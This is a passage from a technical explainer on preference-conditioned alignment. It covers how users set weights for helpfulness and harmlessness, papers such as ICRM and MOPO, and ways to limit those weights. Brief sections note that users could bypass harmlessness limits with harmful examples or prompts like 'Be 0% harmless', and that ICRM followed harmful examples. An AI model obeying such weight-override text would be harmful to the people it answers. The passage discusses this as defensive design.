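Typed numbers and sliders are the simplest option. If the model was trained on weights written as percentages, as MAESTRO was, the application can copy the slider's position into the prompt. Users can see and reuse the exact weights they chose, but they don't know how a weight of 60% will affect the answer, so showing sample answers at a few slider positions would probably help more than a label.

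A system has to convert words like "mostly helpful" into numbers. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a fixed scale for this, but starts from the user's choices. About 450 people made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between films. A language model had already listed reasons for choosing various options and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity for films. After each choice, some participants saw what the system had inferred about them for three dimensions, shown on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love", and could change the level. Each level covers a range of values, and the system uses the midpoint. Other participants could only keep or delete each inference.

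The table compares the resulting preference models with models fitted to the same people's choices alone. Accuracy is measured on choices left out of the fitting and given in percentage points. The last two columns show how strongly participants preferred the summary that used their feedback, where zero means no preference.

| Feedback | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Summary preferred, dilemmas | Summary preferred, films |
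|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Choose a level | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Feedback usually helped, especially after only a few choices. People clearly preferred the keep-or-delete summaries of their taste in films, but these summaries predicted their choices no better. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a system has inferred the right weights, and it's safer to check the weights against choices the system hasn't seen.

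Wojtowicz and colleagues also looked for dimensions in language models' answers and found 15, including conciseness, structure and depth, but didn't test them with people. These dimensions overlapped far more than those for films or dilemmas. They averaged 0.54 on a scale where 1 means unrelated to the others, compared with 0.84 for films and 0.88 for dilemmas. A user who corrects one may therefore change others by accident.

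### Comparisons between answers

Users can also choose between two responses. If they pick the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards, each choice limits what their weights could be. In the earlier example, response A has a higher sum than response B when the weight on helpfulness is above about 44%, so a user who picks A must have a weight above that. Each choice can halve the remaining range if the preferred response changes at the range's midpoint. Four choices would narrow the range to about 6 percentage points if the user were perfectly consistent and the reward models were accurate, but real users would need more.

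*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes UserAlign, which asks the user for successive comparisons to find an answer they like in a pool of ready-made ones. The user has to repeat this process for each question, whereas estimated weights would carry over to later questions.

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weights with a summary of the user's choices. It encodes each choice as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the result to adjust a reward model or a language model. Nobody has to name the objectives in advance, but the user has no weights to inspect or correct.

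They tested it on UltraFeedback with simulated users, half of whom always chose the more helpful response and half the more honest one. They kept only pairs on which the two groups disagreed, so an ordinary reward model could do no better than 50%. With ten example choices, the adjusted reward model nearly matched models trained separately for each group. An adjusted version of the small language model Gemma-2B also adapted to the two groups, but this test measured which existing responses it favoured rather than what it wrote.

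Choices reveal nothing when both groups would make the same one. Suppose a system sees one choice and has to guess which group the user belongs to. If the objectives conflict on that pair, the choice gives the answer. If they agree, the guess is wrong half the time. The error rate is therefore half the share of pairs on which the objectives agree. For normally distributed scores with correlation $\rho$, Kobalczyk and colleagues derive

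$$\text{error}=\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

Given the agreement rates that Lee and colleagues measured, the error would be 13% for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF and 22% for summary quality and faithfulness on Reddit posts. A developer should therefore ask users about pairs that the reward models rank in opposite orders.

### A reward model steered by examples

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model, ICRM, that reads examples before it scores anything. Each example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. For every new response, ICRM then produces a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. Given two responses, it combines them as

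$$\mu=\sigma(u_1-u_2),\qquad \tau=1+\log(1+e^{s_1})+\log(1+e^{s_2})$$

Here $\mu$ is the estimated probability that the first response is preferred, and $\tau$ measures how firm the estimate is. They define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, with parameters $\mu\tau$ and $(1-\mu)\tau$. These parameters work roughly like vote counts for the two responses, so with $\mu=0.75$, a $\tau$ of 4 is like three votes to one, and a $\tau$ of 40 is like thirty to ten.

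Training rewards ICRM for predicting the labelled preference, minus a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. For a single training pair, the best value of $\mu$ is

$$\mu^*=\frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, that is 92% after one example and 99.4% after 16. ICRM's confidence can increase with more examples, but complete certainty is never optimal under its training objective.

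Hong and colleagues tested the balance between answering and refusing on two parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. One part contains harmless prompts, where the reward model should prefer an answer, and the other contains dangerous prompts, where it should prefer a refusal. They mixed examples from the two parts, setting the share of answering examples to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. As that share rose, accuracy rose on the harmless prompts and fell on the dangerous ones. The version built on Llama-3.2-3B covered a wide range of trade-offs, while the one built on Qwen3-4B reached high accuracy on both parts at some settings.

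A second test checked whether ICRM's preferences shift in proportion to the share of reversed examples. If 30% of the examples have reversed labels, ICRM should follow the reversed preference on 30% of new pairs. The table gives the average gap between those two percentages on safety questions, along with the hypervolume in the answer/refuse test, for four ways of training Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Gap: 4 examples | 16 | 32 | Hypervolume: 4 examples | 16 | 32 |
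|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward-model loss | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ICRM without penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| ICRM, fixed penalty | **0.20** | 0.14 | 0.14 | **0.96** | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ICRM, penalty $\lambda/N$ | 0.24 | **0.13** | **0.10** | 0.94 | **0.98** | **0.99** |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement, since ICRM without it does no better overall than the ordinary loss. The hypervolumes also show that the answer/refuse test contains little real conflict. The best version comes very close to a hypervolume of 1, which would mean perfect accuracy on both kinds of prompt. A good scorer can favor both answering harmless questions and refusing dangerous ones. Adding more answering examples then produces a scorer that makes more mistakes on dangerous questions, a balance few users would want.

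ICRM also needs many examples to match an ordinary reward model. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench was 60.5% with one example and 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with none. Few users will supply 64 examples. ICRM followed even examples that favoured harmful or dishonest responses, with up to 89% accuracy.

ICRM steers the scorer, not the language model that writes the answers. A developer could generate several answers and return the one that ICRM ranks highest given the user's examples, or train a language model on ICRM's scores. Hong and colleagues trained a model on the scores for maths, using eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. It solved 53.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 50.4% for a model trained by checking answers against the correct ones. However, this training builds one set of examples into the language model,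 so users can't change them afterwards.

### Inferring weights from the question

In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a small text classifier to set the weights from the user's question alone. They argue that people struggle to say how much honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should each count, for example when they want advice on a sensitive political topic.

The classifier learns from existing human comparisons. For each question, every reward model scores the response that labelers preferred, and the scores become target weights:

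$$w_k^*=\frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.1$$

The idea is that a preferred response already strikes a good balance, so its scores show which qualities matter for that question. With such a small $\tau$, slight differences in the scores change the weights a lot. Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give weights of 73/27, and scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give 95/5. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 0.3 to all of one model's scores would turn an even split into 95/5 without changing how that model ranks responses.

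The preferred answer can also score high on a quality that didn't affect the labeler's choice. Suppose the preferred answer to an innocent question scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, while the rejected answer scores 0.1 and 0.9. The labeler presumably chose the first because it was more helpful, but the formula puts 98% of the weight on harmlessness because it ignores the rejected answer. Using the differences between the two answers' scores would avoid this mistake.

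The method still did well in tests. In one version, ordinary training combines the rewards using the classifier's weights, and users don't set any. The table compares this version with training on equal weights, using Qwen2.5-7B and four objectives. GPT-4o judged the answers. The first two columns give win rates against GPT-4o's answers on AlpacaEval 2 and against an older GPT-4 model's answers on Arena-Hard. The last column gives a score out of 10.

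| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.0% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
| Equal weights | 41.4% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Weights inferred for each question | **47.3%** | **63.5%** | **7.93** |

The equal-weights model was a weak baseline, since it did worse than supervised fine-tuning on two of the three tests. The lead on Arena-Hard shrinks to 1.5 points against the strongest of nine other training methods, and one of those nine scored slightly higher on MT-Bench.

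A second version also accepts weights from users. It resembles Rewards-in-Context but uses the classifier to choose the weightings for part of its training. With equal weights on both objectives, it scored 0.57 on harmlessness and 2.10 on helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context. Because the weights were given in this test, the gain came from better training rather than from guessing what users want.

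Liu, Xu and colleagues also offer a theorem to support their claim that inferred weights outperform fixed ones, but it doesn't prove the claim because it gives only a lower bound on each method's shortfall from the best possible result. The bound for inferred weights shrinks towards zero with more data, but the actual shortfall can be far above it.

Inferring weights saves users effort and allows different weights for each question, which few people would bother to set by hand. But the classifier takes only the question as input, so two people who ask the same thing get the same weights even if they want different things. Because it has learned what labelers tended to prefer, its weights are sensible defaults but a poor substitute for asking users what they want. A cautious design would show users the inferred weights, let them make changes, and never override a weight that a user has set.

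### Restricting the permitted weights

Karouzos and Aletras warn that LambdaMix lets users lower the weight on harmlessness, which may lead to more harmful responses. They recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before release and restricting them where necessary. The risk is substantial in their own results for Qwen3.5-9B, where the safest and least safe settings differ by 1.98 points in harmlessness. This gap implies that answers from the safest setting should win about 88% of comparisons between the two.

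The cheapest limit is a minimum weight, such as 40% for harmlessness. The application can raise any lower request to 40%, which leaves other requests alone but makes part of the slider do nothing. Or it can reserve a share $m$ for harmlessness and divide the rest as the user asked:

$$w_{\text{harmless}}=m+(1-m)\,u_{\text{harmless}},\qquad w_k=(1-m)\,u_k$$

Here $u$ is the user's request and $k$ is any other objective. With $m=40\%$, a request for 100% helpfulness becomes 60/40, and a request for 50/50 becomes 30/70. Moving the slider changes the weights across its whole range, but its labels no longer match the weights.

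The developer has to limit the weights after inferring them from a user's words or examples, or users could get around the limit by choosing harmful examples. If the weights are in the prompt, users may also type their own in the question, such as "Be 0% harmless", so the developer should test whether the model obeys them. With adapters, text in the question can't change the mixture. Neither kind of limit works if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run it at any setting.

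### Why a minimum weight doesn't guarantee a minimum score

Weights set the rate at which helpfulness is traded for harmlessness, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset any loss of harmlessness. In the hunting example, the plain list of animals scores 3 for helpfulness and 0, the lowest possible score, for harmlessness. The list with legal advice scores 2 on both. If the minimum harmlessness weight is 30%, a user who wants as much helpfulness as possible gets weights of 70% for helpfulness and 30% for harmlessness. The plain list then has the higher weighted sum, 2.1 compared with 2.0, despite its harmlessness score of 0.

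Raising the minimum to 40% fixes the problem for this question, because the plain list's sum falls to 1.8. But if the unsafe answer to another question scores 4 for helpfulness, its sum at 60/40 is 2.4, and the unsafe answer wins. The developer can't choose one minimum weight that works for every question without knowing how high an unsafe answer can score for helpfulness. The model may also fail to follow its weights on a particular question, as LambdaMix did in the marketing example.

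### Setting a minimum score during training

Agnihotri and colleagues put the minimum on the result instead. Their method, MOPO, maximizes one primary objective and requires every other objective to reach a threshold. With helpfulness as the primary objective and harmlessness as the other, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[q(y\succ y')\big]\ge b$$

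Here $y$ is the model's answer and $y'$ is an answer from a comparison model. Labelers find $y$ more helpful than $y'$ with probability $p$ and less harmful with probability $q$. A threshold of $b=0.6$ means the model's answers must win at least 60% of comparisons on harmlessness, averaged over prompts. The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

The solution raises the probability of answers with a high value of $p+\lambda q$. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a weight on harmlessness, and training increases it whenever harmlessness falls short of the threshold. If $\lambda$ settles at 1.5, the balance is the same as with weights of 0.4 on $p$ and 0.6 on $q$. Setting a minimum weight doesn't guarantee any particular harmlessness score, whereas with MOPO the developer sets a minimum score and training finds the weight needed to reach it. Estimates of $q$ from limited data contain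 errors, so MOPO applies the threshold to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

The table gives helpfulness and harmlessness scores, in that order, averaged over five runs. PARM guides a frozen language model with a reward model that takes the user's weights as input.

| Starting model | MOPO | PARM | Rewards-in-Context | MODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | **0.29**, **0.26** | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.20 |
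| OpenChat-3.5 | **0.43**, **0.41** | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | **0.48**, 0.46 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.41, **0.47** | 0.32, 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45, **0.47** | **0.48**, **0.47** | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.39 |
| Zephyr-7B | **0.53**, **0.51** | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.35, 0.33 |

MOPO did best on both scores for three of the five models, though some leads are within the variation between runs. With humour as a third objective on Zephyr-7B, it led on helpfulness and humour, but its harmlessness score was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for PARM. These figures measure overall quality and don't show whether MOPO met the minimum. In a separate, more direct test, Agnihotri and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on answer length, and the mean length fell between them in every case.

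Even when the average is within the limits, individual answers can fall outside them, which matters more for safety than for length. For example, suppose the three invented answers have rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the average on the second objective must be at least 4. Always giving (4, 4) meets this requirement, but so does giving (10, 0) 60% of the time and (0, 10) the rest, which averages 6 on the first objective. Ignoring the KL penalty, the mixture is the better solution, although 60% of its answers score zero on the protected objective.

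MOPO's practical version regularly resets its threshold to a fraction of what the model recently achieved, because the right value is unknown in advance. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model wins 60% of comparisons, the new threshold is 54%. If the model then drops to 54%, the next threshold is 48.6%. This rule doesn't prevent a gradual decline, so a developer who needs a firm minimum should keep the threshold constant.

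MOPO takes no weights from users and produces one model for each choice of thresholds. A preference-conditioned model would need to meet the thresholds at every weighting. If it only had to meet a safety threshold on average, very safe answers at one end of the range of weights could offset unsafe answers at the other.

To help keep each answer safe, a developer can withhold the helpfulness reward from any answer that scores below a harmlessness threshold, as the GDPO paper recommends for objectives of unequal difficulty. This removes the incentive to trade safety for helpfulness below the threshold, but the trained model can still make mistakes. The developer can also score each answer before the user sees it and replace any that score too low, though this adds some delay. Both measures depend on the accuracy of the harmlessness scorer.

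### Keeping some objectives out of users' hands

The developer can also give harmlessness a fixed weight and let users adjust only qualities such as humour, formality and length. The walking robots follow this pattern, with a fixed task reward and adjustable styles.

A model can still trade away an objective whose weight is fixed, so it matters which other weights users can adjust. If users can move weight from humour to helpfulness, helpfulness will count for more relative to harmlessness, even though the weight on harmlessness hasn't changed. Because these two objectives conflict so strongly, it is safer to fix both weights and let users adjust only style. The developer should still measure harmlessness at both ends of every style slider, since a brief answer may omit a warning that a longer one would include.

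Menus for tone, answer length or reasoning effort in commercial chatbots don't show whether the model uses preference conditioning. Choosing an option might add a sentence to a hidden prompt, limit the number of tokens, or switch to another model. Only the maker's account of the training can show whether the model learned to follow the setting.
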